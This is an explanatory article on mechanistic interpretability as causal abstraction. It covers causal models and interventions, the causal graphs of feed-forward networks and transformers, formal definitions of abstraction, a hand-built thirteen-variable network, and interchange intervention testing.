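# Mechanistic interpretability as causal abstraction: describing a neural network by a smaller causal graph

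## What does it mean to treat a neural network as a causal graph?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between neurons (the weights), so the people who train a network get a working program that they cannot read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task of explaining this program to turning a compiled binary back into source code.

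Causal abstraction is one way to define a successful explanation of a neural network. The idea comes from the study of causation, where researchers ask when a model with a few variables accurately describes a system with very many. The network is itself an enormous causal model. An explanation is a second causal model, small enough for a person to follow, that predicts what the network does, including after someone changes something inside it. Researchers call the network the low-level model and the proposed explanation the high-level model.

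### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and leaves out probability because the networks it considers are deterministic. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) instead reserves "mechanism" for a whole chain from cause to effect. Y is a parent of X if X's mechanism depends on Y, meaning that for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value the mechanism returns. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. If the arrows never form a loop, one can run the model by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward.

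Suppose a causal model has two variables, X and Y, where X has the constant value 3 and Y's mechanism is Y = 2X. Running the model gives Y = 6. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism, usually with a constant, and lets everything else run as before. If we fix X at 5, Y becomes 10. If we instead fix Y at 10, the constant replaces the rule Y = 2X and removes the graph's only arrow, but X stays at 3 because it never depended on Y. The equation alone does not contain this asymmetry. We can infer that X is 5 if we observe that Y is 10, but we learn nothing about X by setting Y to 10 ourselves. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* explains, which makes it a stronger claim than a curve fitted to inputs and outputs.

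Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a slightly larger example, a circuit with four binary inputs, two intermediate gates and an output gate. Each gate returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The first gate compares inputs one and two, the second compares inputs three and four, and the output gate compares the two results. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0 the gates return 1 and 0, so the output is 0. Holding the second gate at 1 changes the output to 1. Inputs three and four then have no effect on the output, because the intervention cuts the arrows from them to the second gate. Replacing the second gate's rule with another, such as one that returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, is a milder type of intervention, called a soft intervention.

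### A feed-forward network as a graph

The simplest neural networks fit the definition as they stand. In a feed-forward network, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the w's are its weights, b is a constant (the bias) and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, spells out the correspondence. The architecture supplies the graph, the inputs are variables whose values come from outside, every other neuron's activation is a variable inside the model, and the weights, biases and nonlinearity fix the mechanisms. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compress this into a heading: "the compute graph is the causal graph". The reading was not new then. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in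 *Neural Network Attributions*, had already used it to estimate the average effect of an input neuron on an output neuron.

A connection with zero weight has no arrow in the causal graph. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example network with thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons have zero weights for x₃ and x₄, so changing those inputs cannot affect them, and by the definition above x₃ and x₄ are not their parents. The layer structure allows 36 arrows, of which this network has 24. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a trained network usually has an arrow from every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next, though most of these arrows are weak.

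Interventions work as they did in the two-variable case, but they can also put the network in a state that no input produces. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first hidden neuron of the thirteen-variable network is 1 and the second is 0. An experimenter can fix the second at 1 as well and run the later layers, but no input makes both neurons positive, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. Bleher calls the set of activation patterns that real inputs can produce the "neural manifold", and objects that setting neurons to zero by hand takes the network off it. Bleher's method instead changes the input step by step until the chosen neurons are inactive.

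### What transformers change

This picture needs amending for transformers, which include nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Elhage and colleagues call this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer normally has two parts, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer is made of several attention heads that run in parallel and carry information from one position to another. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

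McGrath and colleagues write the stream at layer l and position t as the sum of the stream at layer l − 1 and position t, the attention output, and the MLP output. Each of these quantities becomes a variable indexed by layer and position. In models that predict text from left to right, a mask in the attention layers prevents a variable at a later position from being a parent of one at an earlier position. So far, this is a causal model in the strict sense, with no loops.

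Weights and arrows no longer match one to one. The network applies the same weight matrices at every position, so the graph contains a copy of each mechanism for every token in the text. The same network therefore gives a much larger graph for a thousand-token document than for a ten-token sentence.

Attention breaks the match in another way. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It multiplies a position's query by the keys from that position and all earlier ones, then converts the products into shares that add up to one. These shares determine how much of each value vector goes into the head's output. Because all three kinds of vector are computed from the stream, which depends on the text, the link between position 4 and position 9 can have a strength close to one for one sentence and close to zero for the next, even though the weights are the same. The formalism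 can represent this by treating the attention strengths as variables with their own mechanisms and including an arrow if it matters for at least one input. But the resulting graph is a poor guide to a given sentence, because only a few of its arrows matter for that sentence.

The residual stream also gives the graph far more long-range arrows than a simple layered drawing suggests. Every component adds to the stream and every later component takes its input from it, so each is potentially a parent of all that come after. Elhage and colleagues make these links explicit by multiplying the output weights of an earlier component by the input weights of a later one, and call the products virtual weights. The long links seem to be used. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested every possible head-to-head connection in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and found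 1,051 of the 28,512 statistically significant. The heads in these connections were a median of five layers apart, compared with four for all the pairs tested.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. It is therefore doubtful that a single coordinate is a meaningful variable, which is one reason later work looks for features spread over many neurons.

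### How large is the graph?

The causal graph of a neural network depends on which components are treated as nodes. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. Researchers commonly treat each head and each MLP as a node and add one node for the input and one for the output, which makes 158. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) both report 32,491 edges for this graph. The second paper counts 28,512 of these between pairs of heads, because a head can receive an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, and each route counts as a separate edge. Treating each attention layer as a single node gives 26 nodes and 613 edges under the same counting rule.

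Treating each neuron as a node makes the graph much larger. Elhage and colleagues describe heads of 64 dimensions as common and four MLP neurons per dimension of the stream as typical. With twelve layers of twelve heads each, those proportions give a stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, or 36,864 in the whole model. If each of these neurons can influence every neuron in every later MLP through the stream, the graph has about 623 million edges, not counting those involving attention heads. The count also grows when components have separate nodes at each token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) does this for every head and MLP, and reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 on a short task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, the average on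 the same task is 25.7 million.

| Nodes in GPT-2 small | Number of nodes | Number of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention layers and MLPs | 26 | 613 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 158 | 32,491 |
| Attention heads and MLPs, separately at each token position | grows with the text | about 593,000 on one task |
| MLP neurons only, at one position | 36,864 | about 623 million |

All four rows describe the same network, and nothing in the weights makes one of them the correct description. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers because they saw no settled way to group neurons. They conceded that layers are probably too coarse. Mueller and colleagues list the alternatives, which include groups of neurons and directions that span multiple neurons. The groups alone are too many to search exhaustively, because a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ of them. For 3,072 neurons, that number has 925 digits.

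The right size may vary even within one model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) removed parts of GPT-2-XL, a larger version with 48 layers of 25 heads, while trying to keep its performance on particular tasks. On a numerical task, attention heads remained in only four layers, and each kept all 25, so a description by layers loses nothing. On another task, most of the remaining heads were in the middle of the network, with between one and six per layer, so a description by layers would have hidden most of what the pruning found.

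### Why the complete graph is not yet an explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights already has a complete and correct causal model of it. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in one sense, the low-level causal facts are all known. But writing out a whole language model as one giant mathematical function would only restate its behaviour in another notation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) judge that such a description would do nothing to explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

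In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For a neural network, testing inputs and outputs gives evidence about what it computes, while the weights belong to the physical level. Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the algorithm. Two networks could use the same algorithm with quite different weights, or produce the same outputs using different algorithms. A person would want to know the algorithm to guess what a network will do on an unfamiliar input.

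Geiger and colleagues compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, where many small quantities interact in complicated ways. Researchers in those fields make progress by finding larger-scale features that behave regularly, such as a pressure front or an inflation rate. These features are useful even when the small details are known, so a meteorologist who knew the position of every air molecule would still want to locate the front.

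*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". An experimenter can read every variable exactly, set any of them to any value, and repeat the run as often as the computing budget allows. Meteorologists and economists have much less control over what they study, and economists must usually infer causes from data they did not generate. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that philosophers used to ask, as a thought experiment, how much would remain to be explained if we had unlimited access to a living brain. Many answered that nearly everything would. Researchers now routinely have this kind of access to neural networks.

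The experiments can also be hard to interpret, even with perfect access to the network. McGrath and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Removing an important layer's contribution this way often did less damage than expected, because a later attention layer contributed more and some late MLPs that normally push down the leading answer did so less strongly. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored roughly 70% of what the removal had taken away.

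In their toy version, x is a copy of an input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is 0 when x equals u and is otherwise u. In the intact model, all of y comes through x. But if an experimenter sets x to zero, f becomes u and y is still u. An experimenter who judged x by the effect of removing it would wrongly conclude that x did nothing. A single experiment can therefore mislead even when the full graph is known and every intervention is exact.

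### Where the idea comes from

The question of when a few variables can stand in for many is older than deep learning. In 1961 the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied how to aggregate the variables of a large dynamic system, and Geiger, Harding and Icard cite them for the idea that abstraction comes from ignoring distinctions. Between 2015 and 2017 Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed causal feature learning, which groups fine-grained measurements that have the same effects, and applied it to weather patterns, among other things. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition of when one causal model is a consistent transformation of another. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern singled out the case in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level ones.

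Geiger and several co-authors applied this theory to the internals of language models in 2020 and 2021. The 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared two networks on a hard logic task, classifying how two sentences full of words like "every" and "no" relate to each other. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, and one with an older recurrent design got 46%. The researchers then swapped internal states between inputs to see whether either network followed the tree-shaped logical procedure that had generated the task. They found that the BERT-based network partly followed it, but found no sign that the recurrent network did.

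Meanwhile, a separate group started from the weights. Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a series of articles on "circuits" in image-recognition networks between March 2020 and April 2021, and some of the group later applied the approach to language models at Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, then the dominant method, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first study of this kind was the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular. That paper examined every weight and activation of a small network to find the rule it had learned.

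People still disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" covers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses. The narrow technical sense is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense is any study of a network's internals. The other two senses are social, and refer either to the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety or to interpretability research as a whole. The social senses reflect a history of friction between that community and researchers in natural language processing, who had been analysing language models for years. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts that many of these researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

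Causal abstraction belongs with the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability". In a talk, Geiger (2023), *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, said that pretty much everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within the framework, and that probes and visualisations will not really identify the mechanisms researchers are after. Some authors go further and require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would rule out most of the field's early work. It would exclude even the field's best-known finding, induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, because they account for only part of the path and don't explain how the network recognises the repetition.

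## What must a smaller graph preserve?

A smaller graph has to leave things out, but in causal abstraction it must preserve the effects of interventions. Suppose we change something inside the network, run it, and describe the result using only the small model's variables. If the small model is a correct abstraction, making the corresponding change to it and running it will always give the same description.

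*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of an election. In the low-level model, 99 voters each vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model records only who won and the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Members of a group are all equally likely to respond to an advertisement, so the high-level model can predict the effect of running one. But it has no clear counterpart to fixing the vote of voter 3 alone. A smaller graph preserves the effects of only some interventions, and the definitions in this section differ mainly in how freely a modeller may choose which ones to leave out.

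### The thirteen-variable network

The network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand is small enough to check the rule completely. Its four inputs, each 0 or 1, form two pairs. The network should output true if the two values match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise.

Write a for |x₁ − x₂| and b for |x₃ − x₄|. The first hidden layer holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃), which are the positive and negative parts of the two differences. The first two add up to a, and the last two add up to b. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron then computes

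y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b),

and we read the output as true when y is 0.

The expression inside the ReLU equals 0.01(a + b) minus twice the smaller of a and b, because |a − b| equals a + b minus twice the smaller. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.99, this expression could never be positive, and the output would always be true. The weight of 0.99 makes it slightly positive when exactly one pair is equal, so the output is false. If the 0.99 terms were added instead of subtracted, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, and the output would wrongly be false. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, also subtracts these terms in a larger version of this network, with 1 − ε in place of 0.99.

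| a | b | Second hidden layer | Before the last ReLU | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | true |

The proposed explanation is the circuit of three equality gates from the previous section, where B₁ and B₂ are the gates for the two pairs and C is the output gate. The inputs A₁ to A₄ correspond to x₁ to x₄. B₁ corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer and is 1 when they hold the same number, because both are 0 when x₁ = x₂ and exactly one is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. B₂ corresponds to the other two neurons in the same way, and C is 1 when y is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

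### The requirement as a formula

Geiger and colleagues write the rule as a single equation:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the circuit), and L_i is the network under an intervention i. Solve gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. The function τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the circuit, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the circuit. The two results must be equal for every variable of the circuit, including the intermediate gates, under every intervention that ω translates.

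For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first hidden layer also holds 0, 0, 1, 0, so a is 0, b is 1 and y is 0.01. This translates to B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0, the same values the circuit gives. Fixing the third and fourth hidden neurons at 0 makes b equal to 0, so y falls to 0 and the translated state becomes B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 and C = 1. The corresponding intervention on the circuit fixes B₂ at 1, which also gives C = 1.

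Each of the circuit's seven variables can be left alone, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible interventions, including the one that leaves every variable alone. We don't have to try them all, because an intervention replaces some mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. We only need to check that each gate matches the part of the network it stands for. The hidden neurons match B₁ and B₂ for every setting of the inputs, and the four rows of the table cover C.

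The definition also allows τ and ω to be partial, so some low-level states and interventions may have no translation. Both maps must be surjective, so every high-level state and intervention must be the translation of a low-level one. Finally, ω must preserve order. If one intervention does everything another does and also fixes more variables, its translation must either extend the other's translation in the same way or be identical to it.

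When these conditions hold, H is an exact transformation of L. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) for models that include chance, and their equation compares probability distributions over outcomes. The version above is for deterministic models, which is enough for an ordinary network.

### Why later definitions are stricter

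Beckers and Halpern argue that the 2017 definition accepts pairs of models that nobody would call abstractions of each other, partly because a modeller can choose convenient probabilities for the inputs. It also lets the modeller choose ω separately from τ, and so pair up interventions in odd ways. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also contrasts this separate map with its own approach, which uses a single transformation in place of both τ and ω.

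Their first counterexample uses two unrelated models. Each model has one fixed input, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. The translation maps every state of the first model to the one state that the second model ends up in. The equation then holds, so the second model is an exact transformation of the first. Under this definition, a model of the tides could be an abstraction of our thirteen-variable network.

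Beckers and Halpern first require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs, and call the result a uniform transformation. This rules out matches that depend on a lucky choice of inputs. For example, if we only gave the network two equal pairs, a circuit whose output gate always returned 1 would match it perfectly, but the two would differ on the input 0, 0, 1, 0. Their next definition adds surjectivity, which rules out their unrelated models. Beckers and Halpern say that uniformity already does this, but a translation that sends every low-level state to the same high-level state works for any distribution if no interventions are allowed.

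Uniformity doesn't stop a modeller from choosing ω badly either. For example, X₂ might copy X₁ in one model and be independent of it in another. If the first model allows only interventions that fix X₁, and the second allows only interventions that fix both variables at the same value, the possible results in both are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If ω pairs interventions that give the same result and the states are left untranslated, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the first has an arrow from X₁ to X₂ and the second has no arrows.

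A τ-abstraction removes this freedom by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one if τ maps the set of states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly the set compatible with the high-level one. If no high-level intervention meets this condition, the low-level intervention has no translation. In the copying example, τ leaves states unchanged, so fixing X₁ alone must translate into fixing X₁ alone, and the two models no longer match.

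Because τ is surjective, the high-level model also can't have more detail than the low-level one. Suppose we add an eighth variable to our circuit, a switch that is on in every state we translate from the network. When the switch is off, the gates do something arbitrary. A uniform transformation allows this, even though nothing in the network corresponds to the switch being off. A τ-abstraction rules it out, as does the later definition by Geiger and colleagues, which makes surjectivity part of exact transformation.

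A τ-abstraction still lets the modeller decide which interventions to allow. A strong τ-abstraction takes that choice away. Every possible intervention on the high-level model must be the translation of some low-level intervention, and the equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern give examples that meet the weaker definition and fail this one:

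- **Counting pixels.** The low-level model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. It is therefore impossible to fix one count and leave the other free to take any value, and the high-level model has interventions that correspond to nothing. A single variable for the number of black pixels in the two halves together would be fine.
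- **Energy.** The low-level variables are an object's mass, height and velocity, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so by the rule above it translates into doing nothing. But at a given height and velocity, doubling the mass doubles both energies. We can keep a τ-abstraction here by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities together, but we cannot have a strong one.

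A constructive abstraction adds a condition on τ. The low-level variables must divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus one group for any left over. The value of each high-level variable must depend only on its own group. This excludes the energy model directly, because mass contributes to both energies. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful definition in practice. They also conjectured that any strong abstraction that meets a few minor technical requirements is constructive, so the added condition would exclude little.

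The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the hand-built network, as Geiger and colleagues define the term. Trained networks are harder to fit to this definition because separate concepts often share neurons. When they do, researchers usually describe the layer in new coordinates before forming the groups.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the whole family of abstraction definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. It treats a model as something that answers queries, such as what the output will be after an intervention. An abstraction is then a natural transformation between queries, so translating between the two models before or after answering a query gives the same result. Constructive abstraction most naturally maps high-level queries down to low-level ones, while exact transformation maps specific interventions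 up. The approach also suggests a stricter requirement, that each high-level mechanism should correspond to its own arrangement of low-level mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions would meet it.

### From thirteen variables to seven

A variable mapping is enough to specify a constructive abstraction, because it determines both τ and ω. Geiger and colleagues write it as a pair, Π and π. Π assigns each high-level variable its group of low-level variables and puts the rest in a leftover group. For each high-level variable, π gives a function from the group's values to that variable's values. To translate a complete state, we apply these functions group by group. A low-level intervention has a translation only if it fixes whole groups and leaves the leftover variables alone.

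Geiger and colleagues prove that any variable mapping breaks down into three steps, which we can follow on the network.

**Marginalisation** drops variables from the graph. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit, so we remove its four neurons. Their parents in the first hidden layer now feed directly into the output neuron, whose mechanism becomes the full formula for y in terms of that layer.

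**Merging variables** turns the first two hidden neurons into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, and the other two into another such variable. This step loses no information, but we can no longer intervene on one neuron of a pair by itself.

The variable for the first pair could hold (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). We **merge values** by translating (0, 0) to 1, for equal, and the other two to 0, for unequal. In the output, 0 becomes true and 0.01 becomes false. The model no longer records which input in an unequal pair was larger.

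| Stage | Variables | Arrows | How the model stores the first comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 13 | 24 | two numbers in separate neurons, with their sum in the next layer |
| After dropping variables | 9 | 12 | two numbers in separate neurons |
| After merging variables | 7 | 6 | one pair of numbers |
| After merging values | 7 | 6 | 0 or 1 |

With each step, we can use the model to answer fewer questions. We cannot use the circuit to predict the effect of setting the second-layer neuron that holds a to zero, because we dropped that neuron. We also cannot predict the effect of changing the first hidden neuron without the second. Losing these predictions is reasonable if we want to know how the network compares pairs, but it is a serious loss if we want to find out whether a particular neuron is redundant.

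Dropping variables can also add arrows. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. If we drop the third neuron, the output still depends on x₁ + x₂, so it gains direct arrows from both inputs to represent the influence that used to pass through that neuron. This removes three arrows and adds two, so the graph goes from nine arrows to eight.

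### How merging values goes wrong

Merging a variable's values is safe only if the differences between them have no effect later. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example of this failing in the preprint of *Causal Abstraction*. X can be 0 or 1, and Y = X + 2. Suppose we leave Y unchanged but translate both values of X to True. Fixing X at 0 gives Y = 2, and fixing X at 1 gives Y = 3. Both interventions translate into fixing the new variable at True, so the high-level model would have to return both 2 and 3 for the same intervention. No mechanism can do that, so the high-level model cannot express Y's dependence on X.

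Averages can fail in the same way. Suppose Y = X₁ + 3X₂, and we want to replace X₁ and X₂ by their mean. The settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a mean of 1, but give Y = 2 and Y = 6. If the weights were equal, the mean would determine Y. Beckers and Halpern review a general version of this from Rubenstein and colleagues, in which many input variables affect many outputs through weighted sums. Averaging the inputs and averaging the outputs works there because every input has the same total weight across the outputs.

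A failure is harder to notice when the small model gets every ordinary input right. For the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the last simplification step reduces the first two hidden neurons to one bit, which records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The small model uses this bit to choose whether to output x₁ or x₂. Geiger and colleagues present this as a constructive abstraction, but it doesn't satisfy their equation. If the network receives the input (1, 5) with the two neurons fixed at 3 and 0, their values on the input (4, 1), it outputs half of 3 + 0 + 6, or 4.5. The small model, with its bit fixed at the corresponding value, outputs x₁, which is 1. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, which the bit doesn't record.

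Keeping too many values can also make an explanation worse. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Merging the shades into "red" gives the better causal explanation.

### Activations outside the mapping

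The mapping for the thirteen-variable network covers only some of the values its neurons could hold. An experimenter can set the first two hidden neurons to 1, a state that no input produces. The rule for B₁ counts this as an equal pair because the two numbers are the same. The network adds them and gets a = 2. If the second pair is equal, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means false, but the circuit returns true. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this mismatch by limiting constructive abstraction to values that actual inputs can produce.

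We could fix this case by counting (1, 1) as unequal, but no choice of labels works for every activation. When a is 1, the network outputs false for b = 0 and true for b = 1, so those two values of b must translate to different values of B₂. If we hold the first hidden neuron at 1,000 and the second at 0, the network outputs false for both values of b. But in the circuit, changing B₂ always changes C.

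Beckers and Halpern's original definition requires a translation for every possible value, so the circuit would not qualify if the neurons could hold any real number. Geiger and colleagues allow partial mappings, so the circuit qualifies under their definition, but it is not guaranteed to describe the network correctly when activations are far outside the normal range.

### Equal outputs are not enough

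More than one natural algorithm computes the network's function. An alternative circuit could first compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and then check whether the two results agree. It gives the same output as the original circuit on all 16 combinations of binary inputs, because both circuits return true exactly when the number of 1s is even, which doesn't depend on how the inputs are paired.

The rival still describes this network incorrectly. On the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, both of the network's pairs are equal, so all eight hidden neurons are 0. But the rival's first gate compares x₁ with x₃, and returns 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. A mapping would therefore have to translate the same hidden state into two different values. Choosing other hidden neurons or changing coordinates within a hidden layer would not help, because the hidden layers have already lost the information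 needed to tell whether x₁ equals x₃.

Geiger and colleagues describe a general way to build a mapping that would reveal this problem. A researcher chooses the groups of neurons and how to translate the inputs, then runs each input through both the network and the high-level model. The values a group takes on each input must translate to the value of the corresponding high-level variable. If the same group values require two different translations, the proposed abstraction fails. If not, the researcher still has to test the mapping by intervening, for example by giving a group the values it had on another input.

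More varied inputs can sometimes distinguish rival algorithms by their outputs alone. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* compares four shapes, each of which can be a triangle, square or pentagon. Given triangle, square, triangle, pentagon, the original algorithm returns true because the first two shapes differ and so do the last two. The rival returns false because the first and third shapes match but the second and fourth do not. The two algorithms gave the same outputs before only because each input had two possible values.

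Even the full equation does not determine a single best explanation. We could drop all eight hidden neurons and keep only a table of the correct output for each of the 16 inputs. The table would also be a constructive abstraction, but it would not describe the network's internal steps. At the other extreme, the whole network is an abstraction of itself. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and left the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its complexity to future work.

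## How is a proposed graph tested against the network?

We could check the hand-built network against its circuit with algebra because its designers chose simple weights. A trained network's weights are rarely that simple, so researchers test a proposed explanation by experiment. The usual experiment is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It copies the values of some neurons from one run of the network into another. If those neurons play the role of a high-level variable, copying that variable's value between runs of the small model should have the same effect on the output.

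### Copying values between two runs

A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, and then adds the third. Suppose we suspect that a hidden neuron called L3 holds the intermediate sum. We can test this in five steps:

1. Choose the high-level variable (the intermediate sum) and the neurons that the mapping assigns to it (L3).
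2. Run the network on a source input, such as 4, 5, 6, and record the value of L3.
3. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 3, 5, but fix L3 at the recorded value and let the later neurons respond.
4. Do the same in the small model. The intermediate sum is 9 on the source input, so we fix it at 9 in the run on the base input, and the model returns 9 + 5 = 14.
5. Compare the two outputs.

The network passes if it also returns 14. This would be good evidence because neither input normally gives 14. If L3 had no effect, the network would return 9, the correct answer for the base input. If L3 carried the whole answer, the network would return 15, the correct answer for the source input.

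The same steps work on the thirteen-variable network. Its first two hidden neurons, whose values sum to a, correspond to B₁, and the next two, whose values sum to b, correspond to B₂. We take 0, 0, 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source input, and copy the values of the first two hidden neurons from the source run into the base run.

| Run | First hidden layer | a | b | y | Network's output | B₁, B₂ | C |
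|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source input | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base input, first two neurons from source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true | 0, 0 | 1 |

Both inputs normally give false, but the combined run gives true. The circuit predicts this, because after the swap both of its gates indicate an unequal pair.

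### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single success could be luck, so researchers run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure that *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a set T of base and source pairs,

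IIA = (1/|T|) Σ 1[N(b; Z ← s) = H(b; V ← s)],

where the sum runs over every pair (b, s) in T. N(b; Z ← s) is the network's output on the base input b when the neurons Z have the values they take on the source input s. H(b; V ← s) is the small model's output on b when the variable V has the value it takes on s. We translate the network's output into the small model's terms before comparing them, so y = 0 counts as true. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ.

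If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces each value with itself, so the formula gives the share of inputs on which N(b) = H(b). This is the network's ordinary accuracy, provided that the small model always gives the correct answer. IIA therefore extends accuracy to runs in which we have changed the network's internal values.

IIA is less strict than the equation in the previous section because it compares only the outputs. The equation also requires, for example, that copying the first two hidden neurons leaves the translated value of B₂ unchanged. It is a separate problem to decide how far below 100% the score may fall before we reject the small model.

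The thirteen-variable network is easy to check exhaustively. Each of the 16 inputs can be a base or a source, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 single-source tests for each gate and 512 for both. We can also copy the neurons for B₁ from one source and those for B₂ from another, which gives 16³ = 4,096 double-source tests. With the 16 ordinary runs, the total is 4,624. Many tests are duplicates, because each pair of neurons has only three possible states. The output depends only on the first hidden layer, so nine combinations of states cover all 4,096 double-source tests.

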